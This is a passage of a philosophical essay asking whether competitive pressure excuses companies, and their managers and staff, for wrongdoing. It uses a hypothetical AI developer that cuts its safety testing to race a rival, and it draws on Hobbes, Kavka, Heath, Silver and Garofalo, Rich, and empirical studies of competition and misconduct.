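A defender of the plea could say that this result is unwelcome but may still be true. Lightning can kill people without anyone being to blame. An excuse also doesn't end all responsibility. According to the Carnegie Council's report of a talk by Young, her model offers "no collective absolution", since even people indirectly involved in a harm have a duty to help change the conditions that produce it. The law can also make a company pay for damage without proof of fault.

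The defender is right that a harm can occur without anyone deserving blame. But unlike lightning, the pressure on A comes largely from other companies' decisions, and each of those companies has to show how little choice it had. The plea would excuse every developer only if all of them were about as badly placed as D. If most could have waited without serious loss, most remain to blame, and those with the least to lose by waiting have the weakest excuse.

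Companies might still prefer to talk only about their forward-looking responsibility, which covers supporting reform but not answering for past accidents. Young gives them some encouragement, because she thinks blame often makes people defensive and less willing to act together. Campaigners therefore have a good reason to limit blame when they want developers to support a common testing rule. But this doesn't give injured people a reason to drop their claims, and Young says she does not mean to replace liability. A can owe compensation for the accident and also have a duty to help establish a rule that would make the next one less likely.

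## The market as a Hobbesian state of nature

A developer could accept that it should work for common rules and still ask how much it must be willing to lose by following them before its rivals do. Silver and Garofalo offer the most developed answer. They draw on Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher who asked what people owe one another when none of them can count on the others' restraint. They use Hobbes rather than the idea of duress because duress is a response to an immediate threat, whereas a competitive market keeps companies constantly insecure.

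One of their examples is Allied Irish Banks, which critics blamed for lending too much to property developers before the 2008 financial crisis. Its former chairman, Dermot Gleeson, told an Irish parliamentary inquiry in 2015 that if the bank had stopped lending, its competitors would have taken on its customers within a week "with glee".

### Keeping rules that others may break

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes describes a state of nature, in which no common authority assures people that others will show restraint. People can be in this state without fighting, as long as everyone knows that the others are disposed to attack and that nobody would stop them. They can also be in it with some people and not with others. In a civil war, for example, each side is in a state of nature with the enemy but not among its own members.

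Hobbes thought people could live in peace if everyone followed certain moral rules, which he called laws of nature. These rules always bind in conscience (*in foro interno*), so people must always want to see them kept. But they do not always bind in outward conduct (*in foro externo*), because someone who kept them where nobody else did would become "prey to others" and bring about his own "certain ruin".

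Two families farming a valley with no police or courts would be safer if both gave up their weapons, but a family that disarmed first might lose its harvest to the other. Hobbes would let each family stay armed as long as it sincerely wanted peace, but he would not let it break an agreement after the other family had kept its side, because it would then have nothing to fear from keeping its own.

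Silver and Garofalo draw two conditions for an excuse from this:

1. The agent has no assurance that others will respect the norms that protect it.
2. Breaking a norm is necessary to avoid a setback that would probably leave the agent unable to secure its vital interests.

A vital interest is one so important that no one can fairly be morally required to sacrifice it. Hobbes counted both survival and the means to a decent life as vital interests. Silver and Garofalo assume that survival is a vital interest of many companies, although philosophers dispute whether a company's interests matter morally at all. Merely looking foolish for following a rule that others ignore would not meet the second condition.

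Hobbes was unclear about whether a person who meets these conditions acts rightly or acts wrongly but has an excuse. Silver and Garofalo treat such a person as excused, which fits the case of a company that admits it owed the public more.

### A contest that the state organises

Silver and Garofalo argue that companies remain in a state of nature even though, unlike the two families, they have courts, police and regulators. An authority ends the state of nature only if it makes people generally secure, they say, and governments do not do this for companies. The law stops a company from blowing up a rival's factory, but lets it take all the rival's customers, and nobody goes to prison for driving a competitor into bankruptcy in a price war. Many regulations are even meant to make competition fiercer.

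They compare the market to a government that forces a few people to fight for survival to entertain the public, as in *The Hunger Games*. The government might set rules for the fight, such as a ban on teams, but these wouldn't make the contestants any safer. The ban on teams is a good parallel to antitrust law, which may discourage Developer A from agreeing with its rivals to all test for eight weeks.

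In other ways the comparison makes companies seem more excusable than they are. The contestants are forced to compete and die if they lose. A's founders chose to compete, and if A closes, its investors lose only what they put in and its staff can look for other jobs. Silver and Garofalo accept much of this. They think unemployment benefits and similar protections usually keep individual employees out of the state of nature, so any excuse would belong to the company itself.

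Joseph Heath, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, also thinks that society sets up market competition deliberately, but he pays more attention to why. His *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007) compares business with sport. When one athlete trains harder, the others have to as well, and when one takes steroids, the others come under pressure to take them. We welcome the pressure to train because it produces better performances and usually healthier athletes. Sports authorities ban steroids because they damage athletes' health.

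Competing on price and quality is like an athlete's training. As a business equivalent of steroids, Heath describes Hungarian paprika makers who in 1994 ground old paint, much of it containing lead, into the spice to improve its colour. Their rivals came under pressure to do the same, and the practice spread so widely that officials ordered all the paprika in the country off the shelves. He thinks a company should "take the high road" even if it loses business. If it copies its rivals' misconduct instead, their behaviour provides, in his view, "at best an excuse for doing so, never a justification".

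*Joseph Heath's Ethics for Capitalists* (Mejia and Mass, 2024) reviews Heath's later book on the subject. The book allows people in business to pursue their own interests in ways broadly consistent with the purpose of competition, but expects them to avoid or at least minimise harm to outsiders. Mejia and Mass object that managers would find these principles hard to apply, since few are trained to recognise every market failure. A's case is not difficult. Cutting the tests is more like putting paint in paprika than like cutting the price, because it spares A an expense by putting strangers at risk. The purpose of competition therefore does not permit A to do it, though A might still have an excuse.

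### Defensive and offensive violations

Kavka applied Hobbes to business in *When Two 'Wrongs' Make a Right* (1983). He calls a violation defensive if its motive is to avoid the disadvantage of keeping a rule that others break, and offensive if its motive is to gain an advantage over people who keep the rule. In one of his examples, a manufacturer has staked his life's work on a sale to a foreign government. Corrupt new officials demand a bribe, which several rivals would gladly pay. Kavka thinks the manufacturer may pay it, provided that no law forbids it and that refusing would not reduce corruption.

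He usually describes defensive violations as permissible, so he offers companies more than an excuse. But he also sets four restrictions:

1. No effective legal authority punishes violations of the rule.
2. The company is vulnerable enough for its rivals' violations to threaten it.
3. The vital interests of its owners or employees depend on its survival.
4. The interests it protects outweigh both the harm to innocent people and the unfairness to rivals who still keep the rule.

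Hobbes supplied the first two restrictions. Kavka thought Hobbes had overlooked the fourth, and illustrated it with two enemies trapped in a lift, each pointing a gun at the other. Each may keep his gun raised in self-defence. But if the lift is full of children who could die in a shootout, it is highly debatable whether either may keep his gun raised.

The same restriction made Kavka doubt Lockheed president Carl Kotchian's defence for bribing Japanese officials to secure an aircraft sale. Kotchian said that competitors would have paid if Lockheed had not, and that its workers and shareholders badly needed the deal. But some senior officials lost their posts when the bribes came to light, and Kavka suggests that Lockheed might have achieved the same result by refusing to pay and exposing the demand.

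He also thinks leading companies have a special duty to follow the rules, because others are more likely to copy what they do. This applies to frontier developers, whose rivals study each release and each revision of a safety framework.

### Heath's objection and the duty to lobby

In a 2018 article that Silver and Garofalo quote, Heath objected that the difference between defence and offence lies only in "what is going through your mind". People in a race tend to see others' violations as offensive and their own as defensive. A would say it cut its tests because B was about to release, and B might say it cut its own because it expected A to release first. If both believe what they say, the distinction makes both feel entitled to continue.

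This is a serious problem for anyone judging companies from outside, but motives still matter. Managers who cut tests because they fear closure may deserve less blame than managers who cut them to get a larger bonus, and internal records sometimes show which motive they had. Heath's objection is more damaging to a rule that companies apply to themselves, because managers can easily persuade themselves that they are acting in defence.

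Heath proposed that competitive pressure excuses a company only if it has lobbied for a system that would have prevented it from acting wrongly, which outsiders can check. In 2007 he had asked only that companies not oppose rules that correct market failures. He had criticised American carmakers for lobbying against compulsory seat belts and catalytic converters.

Heath's 2018 article also discusses American paper companies that burned more fossil fuel to qualify for a tax credit the government had intended to reduce dependence on it. PRI (2009) reported that the industry could gain as much as eight billion dollars. According to Silver and Garofalo, Heath describes the companies as trying to avoid bankruptcy. Under Heath's condition, a paper company would have to ask Congress to close the loophole before it could defend itself by pointing to its rivals' use of it.

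The condition fits Hobbes well. Someone bound in conscience to want peace should be willing to ask for an authority that would make peace safe, much as the pottery manufacturers asked Parliament for a law. Lobbying also costs little compared with the tests. A could campaign for an eight-week rule for a small fraction of the $200 million it would lose by waiting.

The ease of meeting Heath's condition is also a weakness, because a company could gain an excuse by supporting a bill it expects to fail. Stanford GSB (2019) describes research on a subtler tactic, in which firms do slightly more than the law requires so that voters, activists and politicians see less need for strict rules. An AI developer could publish a respectable safety framework for this reason while supporting a weak law. Judging whether a company meets Heath's condition therefore requires evidence of what it asked for, whether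 the proposal would have required the missing tests, and whether the company kept pressing for it.

Even sincere lobbying doesn't show that A had to cut its tests this time, so it is better treated as necessary for the excuse but not sufficient.

### Net disadvantage and necessity

Silver and Garofalo try to make the excuse depend on facts about the market instead of the company's motive. They propose that a company has an excuse if breaking the norm was necessary to avoid a net competitive disadvantage. A competitive disadvantage is a weakness relative to rivals, such as higher costs or a later release. "Net" means the company must count its strengths too. If A's model is late but much better than B's, A may have no disadvantage overall.

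The necessity test rules out the excuse if reasonable managers would have seen a less harmful way to avoid the disadvantage. A company may also have to accept one disadvantage if it would still be ahead overall. It must show that it reasonably expected the violation to protect it, though it need not have been certain. This is hard to show in a market with unclear boundaries or unpredictable new entrants.

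Gleeson's defence of his bank would struggle to establish necessity. He told the inquiry that refusing new loans would have damaged the bank, but less than the crash did. The bank could have answered that nobody foresaw the crash, but that would be a plea of ignorance.

A company with this excuse may still owe compensation to the people it injured, and its managers cannot use the excuse to escape blame for their own part. The excuse also covers few inexpensive duties. Silver and Garofalo think lobbying is rarely costly enough to put a company at a disadvantage, so competition seldom excuses a failure to lobby. But they treat lobbying as a separate duty, so on their account it seems that a company that never lobbied could be to blame for that and still have an excuse for cutting its tests, unless lobbying would have had a realistic chance of making the cut unnecessary.

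### Developer A with and without a cushion

Suppose there are two versions of Developer A. Rich A has enough cash for eighteen months. If it tests for eight weeks, it will lose a tenth of its 50 million users to B. Poor A is just as large but has almost no cash, and it will close if it takes eight weeks to test. No law requires the tests in either case.

| Test | Rich A | Poor A |
|---|---|---|
| Kavka's four restrictions | No defence, because it can survive | Permissible only if its people's vital interests outweigh the harm to others |
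| Heath's lobbying condition | No excuse unless it lobbied for common rules | No excuse unless it lobbied for common rules |
| Silver and Garofalo on vital interests | No excuse, because it can survive | Excuse if nothing less harmful would have saved it |
| Silver and Garofalo on net disadvantage | Possible excuse if the loss is substantial and unavoidable | Excuse if nothing less harmful would have saved it |

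The main disagreement about Poor A is over the people it might hurt. Kavka would weigh the danger to them against the interests of A's owners and staff. He gives the doubtful case of a company that advertises a dangerous product deceptively to keep up with an unscrupulous competitor. He thinks the company should probably refrain if its owners and employees could recover from its failure and the deception would seriously harm consumers. Poor A's engineers could probably find other work, so he would be unlikely to permit A's early release. In a note, he allows an excuse or a lighter punishment when someone had a great deal at stake and the harm to others only just outweighed it. Poor A might qualify if the missing tests concerned minor faults.

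Silver and Garofalo's two conditions don't include this weighing, so Poor A could be fully excused however serious the danger was. Under Heath's condition, Poor A could lose that excuse if it had spent the previous two years opposing a testing law. Hughes uses Hobbes's phrase to ask whether an honest business must make itself "prey to others" by obeying a law that its rivals break. He answers yes for laws that settle who may use which resources, such as tax laws. His argument doesn't cover every law, but if it covers one that requires safety tests, Poor A would have to run the tests and close.

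### Whether a disadvantage threatens survival

The theories also differ on Rich A, and Silver and Garofalo's own position on it seems inconsistent. Rich A and B start with 50 million users each. If Rich A waits, it will have 45 million and B will have 55 million. That is a disadvantage, but Rich A will still be a large company with plenty of cash. If every disadvantage threatened survival, every company except the leader in each market would be close to having an excuse.

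They say that the disadvantage must be substantial, but they also argue for taking even modest ones seriously. A company can survive one decision not to pollute when its rivals do, but a policy of never polluting may ruin it. Rich A could argue the same way. If it loses a tenth of its remaining users each time it runs the full tests, and never wins any back, it will have fewer than half its original users after seven releases (0.9^7 ≈ 0.48).

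That gives Rich A good reason to worry about its long-term policy, but it is a poor excuse for cutting the tests on this model, because the company has eighteen months to seek a common rule, find faster tests or attract new customers. The calculation also assumes that users never return, even if B's hastily tested model fails them. Hughes notes that a company with a distinctive brand can resist rivals' price cuts better than one selling an identical product. A reputation for careful testing might protect Rich A in a similar way, especially among hospitals and banks. Hughes also warns that businesspeople may deceive themselves about whether they could survive.

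Silver and Garofalo note that half of new American businesses fail within five years, so closure is a real danger for many companies. But a company's cash, debts and expected losses are better evidence of that danger than its position relative to rivals. If the excuse rests on survival, the test should be whether the company would probably have failed, with competitive disadvantage as one piece of evidence. Rich A has no excuse under this test because it would probably have survived.

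### Companies that cut first

Hobbes thought a lack of assurance that others would follow the rules was enough to excuse breaking them, even if no one else had broken them yet. Silver and Garofalo therefore accept that a company may have an excuse for being the first to adopt an unethical practice, if moving first brings a real advantage and waiting would leave it at a substantial net disadvantage. Kavka's version is narrower because it counts a violation as defensive only if others are not complying.

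In AI, early releases can attract users and investors, so many developers could claim that they had to move first. Suppose two companies, A and B, have always tested for eight weeks. B suspects that A is about to cut its tests and cuts its own first. A then cuts its tests because B has. If both have an excuse, neither is to blame, even though a suspicion that may have been false has endangered the public.

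The necessity test rules out some of these claims. B would have to show that it could not have asked A about its plans, prepared a limited release or waited for better evidence. A's published promise of eight weeks should also have given B some assurance. But many safety frameworks are too vague for outsiders to predict what a company will do, and a clause that lets a company relax its safeguards when rivals are careless makes its promise less reassuring to those rivals. Developers who want to appeal to a lack of assurance should first do what they can to assure others, for example by letting independent evaluators confirm that they have run their tests.

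If B skipped those steps, it has a much weaker excuse than A, which was responding to something B had already done. B acted on a guess and made A's fear reasonable. A sensible version of the theory would require stronger evidence from a company that is first to cut safety, since its mistake can start a race that nobody else wanted.

### Strangers outside the contest

The most serious problem is that the theory was built for people who threaten one another, as the families in the valley and the gunmen in the lift do. A may be in a state of nature towards B, but not towards the people its model injured, who live under the same courts as A and have no power to ruin it. Even if A has no assurance about B, it is hard to see why that should weaken what A owes to them.

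A defender could answer that A has an excuse for breaking a norm if keeping it would expose A to ruin, no matter whom the norm protects. If one of the families usually gives water to travellers, it might have an excuse for stopping during a siege, even though the travellers threaten nobody. That seems right for withholding help, but it is much less convincing if the family poisons a stream the travellers use, to keep its enemies away. Releasing a dangerous model is closer to poisoning the stream, because A creates the risk itself.

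Silver and Garofalo's necessity test does not solve this problem. A release fails the test if a less harmful option would have protected the company, but the test sets no limit on the harm when no such option exists. If Poor A could survive only by releasing a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping someone kill 100,000 people, the release would pass the test despite an expected toll of 100 deaths.

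Their own account of excuses provides a better answer. It makes an excuse depend on whether we can still infer that the agent cared too little about its victims. If Poor A skipped a test for minor errors to avoid closing, we might hesitate to infer this. If it knowingly accepted an expected 100 deaths to stay in business, the threat of closure explains the decision but does not make its concern for those people any more adequate. The theory therefore needs a third condition, that the harm risked was not out of proportion to the interest protected. Kavka's fourth restriction is similar, though he uses it mainly to decide whether the act was permissible.

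Silver and Garofalo respond to serious harm mostly by asking what society should do about the market. If competition is too valuable to give up, they suggest, society may have a duty to reduce the damage it causes. If its benefits do not justify the damage, the state could take over the industry or create a controlled monopoly, which could no longer use pressure from rivals as an excuse. A testing rule that applies to all developers would be less drastic, since it could let them keep competing on everything else.

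## Whether a company can be excused

Silver and Garofalo offer their excuse to the company and not to the people who run it. An obvious objection is that a company is the wrong kind of thing to excuse:

1. Pressure excuses wrongdoing because people feel fear and have limited strength to resist it.
2. A company feels no fear and has no such frailty.
3. So pressure cannot excuse a company.

If this argument is sound, Developer A has no excuse for releasing early, no matter how close it was to ruin, although its managers might have excuses of their own.

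### Whether a company can do wrong

Only an agent that can do wrong needs an excuse, and some scholars deny that companies are such agents. As Silver and Garofalo explain, some regard companies as legal fictions, while others treat a company's name as shorthand for people such as its shareholders or employees. On either view, there is no separate company to excuse, so we should ask only whether the people involved can be excused.

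*The Moral Agency of Corporations and its Implications for Criminal Law Theory* (Rich, 2016) defends the opposite view, drawing on the philosopher Peter French. French argued that a company has an internal structure for making decisions, and that when its staff act according to that structure, we can properly describe what they do as the company's own act. If A's release committee follows the company's rules and votes to release a model, the release is A's act, but a committee member's shoplifting on the way home is not.

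Christian List and Philip Pettit, whose work Rich also uses, argue that a group can reach a judgement that none of its members holds. Suppose A's three directors agree to release a model early only if waiting would ruin the company, no safer option would save it, and the risk to the public is small. They vote on each condition separately.

| Condition | Director 1 | Director 2 | Director 3 | Majority |
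|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting would ruin A | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No safer option would save A | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The risk to the public is small | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each director thinks a different condition fails, so each would prefer to wait. But a majority thinks each condition is met, so the company's procedure requires release. A sceptic could say that this is still only three people following a rule they chose. That is a good reason to hold the directors responsible, but it doesn't explain whose judgement the release expressed, since no director judged that the company should release.

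Even philosophers who accept this view usually exclude very small firms. Gómez-Jara Díez (2011), in *Corporate Criminal Liability in the Twenty-First Century*, argues that a company not fully separate from its owners has a diminished capacity for guilt, like an immature person. That would make it exempt, or partly exempt, rather than excused. If D, the small developer three months from closure, is really two founders and a dozen engineers, the founders should answer for what it releases.

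### Whether a company can be afraid

Lord Thurlow, an eighteenth-century English judge, said that companies have "neither bodies to be punished, nor souls to be condemned". Many philosophers who think companies can act still deny that they can have emotions. In *Can Corporations Experience Duress?*, Rich (2018) accepts that duress excuses people because of their great fear, but argues that a company can also be afraid, through the fear of its members.

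Her first example is a company called We Love This, which runs a website about things it loves. Its three members decide that loving someone means being happy to see them, being sad when they leave and wishing them well. They then vote on each condition for a film actor named Ray. Each member meets a different two of the three conditions, so none of them loves Ray. But each condition gets two of the three votes, so by its own rule the company loves him.

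The example shows that a company can hold an attitude that no member holds, but it is less convincing about emotion, because counting votes does not seem to create love. Rich's better example is a board that is angry with a competitor and spends the whole year's marketing budget on one Super Bowl advert ridiculing it. The advert is bad business, and we can't explain why the company bought it without mentioning the anger. Rich thinks an emotion belongs to the company when it affects what the company does, even though only the members feel it.

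She then compares two gun companies, each with five directors who must decide whether to sell weapons to a criminal gang. At the first, Guns Ltd., two directors favour the sale and three oppose it. The gang kidnaps the child of one opponent, who changes sides, and the sale is approved three to two. Rich denies that the company acted under duress, because two of the three votes came from greed. At the second, The Right Guns, only one director favours the sale. The gang kidnaps relatives of two others, who change sides, and the sale is again approved three to two. This time fear was the main cause, so Rich thinks it accurate to say the company acted out of fear.

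Collins argues in *‘The Government Should be Ashamed’* that companies can have a different kind of emotion. Collins separates how an emotion feels from its functional side, which consists of judgements, goals and intentions. Someone who regrets a lie judges that it was wrong, aims to make amends and intends to apologise, and usually also feels a pang. An organisation can have the judgement, the goal and the intention even if no member shares them, but only its members can feel the pang.

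Collins writes about shame and remorse, not duress, but the same division applies to fear. A was afraid in the functional sense, even if every manager was calm, because it judged that B's release threatened it, aimed to avoid the loss and decided to cut its tests. But if fear excuses people because it is hard to resist, functional fear does little to excuse A. Rich imagines a parent who helps mass murderers to save a child, then explains that they were not scared and had simply concluded that their child's life was worth more than thousands of others. She thinks that parent should have no defence. A company with only functional fear is in much the same position.

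The second premise is therefore too strong. A company can act out of fear, but the kind of fear that might excuse it has to be felt by people.

### The managers of IG Farben

Rich's main historical example is IG Farben, a German chemical company that worked for the Nazi government. It used slave labour, built a factory next to Auschwitz and held the patent for Zyklon B, the poison used in the gas chambers. After the war, its directors told an American military tribunal that they had feared for themselves and their families if they refused. Rich writes that the judges accepted this excuse for most of the crimes, but not for the decision to build beside Auschwitz in order to use its prisoners.

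The verdicts support the example less than Rich suggests. The tribunal convicted nine managers of plunder and five of slave labour, according to the trial volume published by Legal Tools. Lindner's *A History of the I.G. Farben Trial* reports that prosecutors charged 24 of the company's top managers, not the company itself. So the case shows how judges treated frightened executives, and Rich has to extend it to the company.

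One of the judges, Paul Hebert, also rejected the managers' account. In the trial record reproduced by the Mazal Library, he wrote that Farben's managing board had "willingly cooperated" in using forced labour because its aims coincided with the government's. He accepted that there was a reign of terror in Germany, but not that it had caused their decisions. According to another Mazal Library page, he thought Farben expected the regime's support and rewards in return.

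If Hebert was right, Farben resembled Guns Ltd., which acted mainly out of greed. Rich herself says the excuse should succeed only if fear actually caused the conduct and did not merely exist alongside self-interest. That condition is very hard for A to meet, because A stood to profit from the early release it says it made out of fear, whereas someone forced by a gangster to take part in a robbery usually gains nothing from it.

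### A stricter test for companies

Although Rich thinks The Right Guns acted out of fear, she would not excuse the company. One reason is that, unlike a frightened individual, the company included people who were not frightened and could have resisted. The two directors who voted against the sale had received no threats, yet they went along with the result. Rich thinks they should have done more to stop the crime, even if this meant going outside the company's voting rules.

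Her other reason is that people choose to create companies, and the state gives companies privileges that individuals lack. The most important one here is limited liability, which spares shareholders from paying debts the company cannot cover, including compensation for an accident. It seems fair to expect more courage from an organisation whose owners have this protection.

Limited liability moves some of a company's risk onto strangers, which is a reason for extra care. That reason holds even if, as someone might object, limited liability exists to benefit the public by encouraging investment and is not a favour that companies must repay. The point about members who could resist doesn't depend on privileges, so it would also apply to a large partnership without limited liability.

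Rich would still excuse a company when fear is pervasive among the people in charge of the decision. She imagines someone threatening all the workers in a factory one night until they hand over explosives that they know will be used to destroy an empty building. The senior managers are at home, so the decision falls to the workers, who are all afraid. Rich thinks their fear would probably excuse the company.

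A's case falls well short of this. Rich's excuse concerns fear for the safety of people close to the company, not fear for its market share. Even if commercial fear counted, A would have to show that almost everyone involved in the decision felt it, because a single calm director who knew about the missing tests could have objected.

### Excuses that do not need fear

The first premise of the argument against excusing companies can also be doubted. Rosen, for example, thinks duress can excuse people who give in with a clear head. *The Power of Excuses* lists tiredness, poverty and a looming work deadline among the excuses people give, none of which has to involve fear. Tiredness is still a human weakness, but some excuses don't require any weakness.

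Ignorance is the clearest excuse. Brown (2022) argues in *Group excuse from blameless ignorance* that if groups are morally responsible, they can plausibly have this excuse just as individuals can. A government might say it did not know how infectious a new coronavirus variant was. Similarly, if A had run all eight weeks of tests with proper care and no known test could detect the fault, A would deserve no blame for missing it.

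A company's ignorance can be harder to judge than a person's, because one employee may know what the others do not. If a tester at A had reported the fault but the managers never opened the report, they might truthfully say they did not know. A would still be to blame for having no reliable way to get warnings to them. In the actual case, A did not know about the fault because it skipped the tests that might have found it, so its ignorance resulted from the wrong and cannot excuse it.

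A company can also lack a fair opportunity to do what it should. Suppose a flood destroys A's computers the night before it has promised to send a hospital an urgent safety warning, and the warning arrives a day late. A would be excused because it had no way to send the warning on time, regardless of whether it was afraid.

Tanguay-Renaud (2011), in *Puzzling About State Excuses as an Instance of Group Excuses*, similarly concludes that some excuses may still be open to states, though not the same range as for individuals. The objections to excusing a state include its lack of consciousness, doubts about whether its interests have value, and the high standard of impartiality we expect from it. The conclusion seems right for companies too. But competitive pressure is harder to accept as an excuse than ignorance or a flood, because A knew what it was doing and could have waited. A would have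 to argue that waiting would have harmed it too much.

### Whether a company's survival matters in itself

Silver and Garofalo acknowledge a further difficulty with that plea. Breaking a moral rule to survive excuses A only if its survival is worth protecting for A's own sake. Many philosophers who think companies can act and do wrong deny that it is. List and Pettit, for example, hold that companies have no right to such protection because they cannot feel pain or anything else. On that view, companies have duties to us, but asking them to close isn't unfair to them.

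A few philosophers disagree. Thomas Donaldson grants companies some minimal rights, including a right to exist, and Silver has argued elsewhere that companies meet the criteria of several theories of moral status. Silver and Garofalo do not settle the dispute, but they say that anyone who wants to apply their excuse to a company must accept this minority view.

A company's survival seems to matter because of what happens to people. Suppose a larger company buys D, keeps all its staff, carries on its work and then dissolves D as a legal entity. Nobody has suffered a serious loss, even though D no longer exists. If D instead dismissed everyone and survived only as a name on a register, its survival would be worth very little.

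A company could answer that it was protecting its members. Kavka took this approach, holding that any right a company has to defend itself must come from its members. Silver and Garofalo reply that the members' own vital interests are usually safe. This is a strong reply to a claim for a full excuse, but losing a job or a home is still a hardship. Managers who cut safety tests to spare their staff may therefore have some mitigation, though the company does not.

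Silver and Garofalo also suggest that even if companies have no excuse, the rest of us may lack the standing to blame them, because most of us might do the same under similar pressure and because the public set up the competitive market and benefits from it. They think this would leave companies in much the same position as an excuse would. But an act can still be blameworthy when someone lacks the standing to criticise it. A would still owe an apology, and the people its model injured could demand one. Even if they once enjoyed the low prices that competition brings, they did not thereby agree to untested products.

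### Acting in a firm and acting for it

Silver and Garofalo distinguish between acting *in* a firm and acting *for* it. An employee who signs a report to keep a job is acting in the firm, while a chief executive who approves a release is acting for it, because that decision is the firm's. Competition affects the company directly, but an employee usually feels it as an instruction from a manager.

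A manager at A might tell an engineer to sign a statement that all eight weeks of tests are complete or be dismissed. Unlike B, the manager has made both a threat and a demand. Silver and Garofalo think such a threat may be a form of duress that excuses the employee, though it would not meet the criminal law's requirement of violence. The strength of the excuse depends on the engineer's circumstances. An engineer with savings and two other job offers could refuse without much hardship. One who supports a sick parent and would have to leave the country without the job has a much stronger excuse, but it would still be weak if the engineer knew that the missing tests checked whether the model would help with biological weapons.

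Often nobody makes an explicit threat, but staff notice that people who delay releases do not get promoted. Sepinwall (2022), in *Corporate Coverture*, compares this with coverture, an old legal doctrine under which a husband answered for many of his wife's crimes. Sepinwall calls the doctrine sexist and is glad the law abandoned it, but thinks one of its ideas applies to employers. On this idea, someone at the top of a hierarchy can direct a subordinate without giving a specific order, if the direction is constant and the subordinate cannot easily escape the penalties. Responsibility for what the subordinate does may then pass to the company. The idea fits a junior tester better than a well-known researcher whom several rivals would readily hire.

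If the chief executive overrules a safety lead who recommends finishing the tests, the lead may have nothing to excuse. But Rich's criticism of the directors who voted against the gun sale suggests that one objection may not be enough. In her thesis, she argues that a member who learns of wrongdoing has a responsibility to the company to make it known, though she leaves open whether a member who stays silent is personally at fault. For the safety lead, this would mean taking the objection to A's board. If the danger was grave and the board ignored it, the lead might also have to tell a regulator. And if the lead later told customers that the model had passed all its tests, having been overruled would not excuse the lie.

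The chief executive has the fewest excuses. Losing the job would seldom threaten an executive's vital interests, and nobody else at A had as much power to find another option. An executive could plead duress if a criminal had kidnapped their child, or ignorance if a careful reading of the test reports would have revealed nothing wrong, but neither excuse has anything to do with B.

An executive might instead appeal to loyalty. Silver and Garofalo point out that if a company would have an excuse for doing something wrong, its managers may think they owe it to the company to do it. They leave open whether this duty could justify the managers' actions. It shouldn't, because an excuse does not make an act permissible. A lawyer owes a client loyalty, but a desperate client who would have an excuse for lying in court can't oblige the lawyer to lie too. Likewise, even if A would have an excuse for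 releasing early, its chief executive would have no duty to order the release.

### Whether blame can disappear

If the company can blame its managers, the managers can blame the company and the engineer can cite a threat, the injured people may find nobody to hold responsible. One safeguard is that one party's excuse does not automatically excuse another. A company's excuse does not cover its managers, and likewise an employee's excuse may not cover the company. Rich reports that the law has not settled whether a company can rely on an employee's duress. In her view, it could do so only when the fear was pervasive.

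An excuse can also show who is more to blame. If the engineer signed the false statement because a manager threatened dismissal, the manager has to answer for the threat as well as for the missing tests. If the manager made the threat because the chief executive had set an impossible release date, the chief executive shares the blame for the threat. But excusing the engineer does not have to make anyone else guiltier, because blame is not a fixed quantity. If the engineer made an honest and reasonable mistake in signing, there may be no one else to blame.

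The three directors who voted on separate conditions are a more difficult case. Each thought the early release was wrong and followed a procedure that looked reasonable. But they could see the result and had the power to stop it. By Rich's standard they should have set the procedure aside, so they share the blame for the release.

Sometimes nobody in a company can see the whole problem. Suppose A has three testing teams, and all three drop the same check because each reasonably believes another team will run it. A fault gets through as a result. Defenders of corporate agency use cases like this to argue that a company can be at fault even when each person in it acted reasonably. On their view, A is to blame because it had no system for comparing the teams' plans. Critics would look for the executive who should have created one, and if no executive could have foreseen the problem, they would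 have to accept that nobody is to blame. A might still owe the injured people compensation.

A's actual decision was much simpler, because its managers knowingly cut the tests and had the authority to continue them. Those managers can't pass their share of the blame to the company, whatever philosophers conclude about it.

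## What studies show about competition and wrongdoing

A's managers would have a stronger excuse if most decent people in their position would also have cut the tests. Researchers have studied how often ordinary people do wrong when competition rewards it, both in experiments with small sums of money and in the records of other industries.

### Forty-five experiments on one question

Earlier experiments had given conflicting answers about how competition affects moral behavior. For *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) therefore asked independent teams to design new ones. They chose designs at random from 95 entries and ran 45 of them online in January 2022, with 18,123 participants in all. Each experiment compared people who were competing with people who were not.

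In one design, participants solved puzzles and reported their own scores, earning £0.10 for each answer they said was correct. In the competitive version, anyone who reported a higher score than a randomly chosen opponent earned another £0.70, which increased the reward for lying. In another design, some participants competed for a £10 prize in a dull task, and then everyone decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity.

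Taken together, the experiments showed that competition made behaviour slightly worse, by 0.086 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's behaviour typically varies). If you picked one competitor and one non-competitor at random, the competitor would have behaved worse about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if competition made no difference.

The results also varied widely. Seven designs gave some evidence that competition made behaviour worse, two that it made behaviour better, and 36 showed no clear effect. The designs that other teams rated more highly showed no clear effect overall. Huber and colleagues did not compare designs by the strength of their social norms, so it is unclear whether norms kept the effect small.

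These experiments give little support to the idea that competition in itself makes ordinary people do wrong. A could fairly reply that losing millions of customers is far more serious than missing a £0.70 bonus, and that larger stakes might well have a larger effect. But A would then be relying on how much it stood to lose rather than on competition itself.

### New York's emissions garages

The stakes are more realistic in New York State's car emissions tests, which private garages carry out. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't compete by charging less, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. Other people then breathe the pollution from those cars.

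In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million vehicle tests done at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles was associated with a rise of about 0.07 percentage points in a garage's pass rate. Only 7% of cars failed, so this amounts to passing about one in every 100 cars that should have failed (0.07 ÷ 7 = 0.01).

Garages that are close together might have high pass rates for reasons other than competition, such as learning tricks from one another. Bennett and colleagues looked at garages that have no customers to lose because they test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police force's. Nearby rivals did not make these garages more lenient. The effect was also concentrated in older cars, where the rules made it easier to hide a fault by clearing the car's computer before the test.

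New garages responded to each rival about four times as strongly as established ones, and 40% of the new garages stopped testing within a year. This suggests that competition pushes hardest on businesses that are struggling to survive. It gives some support to D, the small developer three months from closure, and less to A, which is large and established.

Many garages stayed strict despite having rivals nearby. Of the garages with a nearby rival, 9.1% were in the strictest tenth of the state, compared with 10.9% of those without one. Nearby competition may explain only a small part of the cheating. Earlier studies of an older kind of test in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed.

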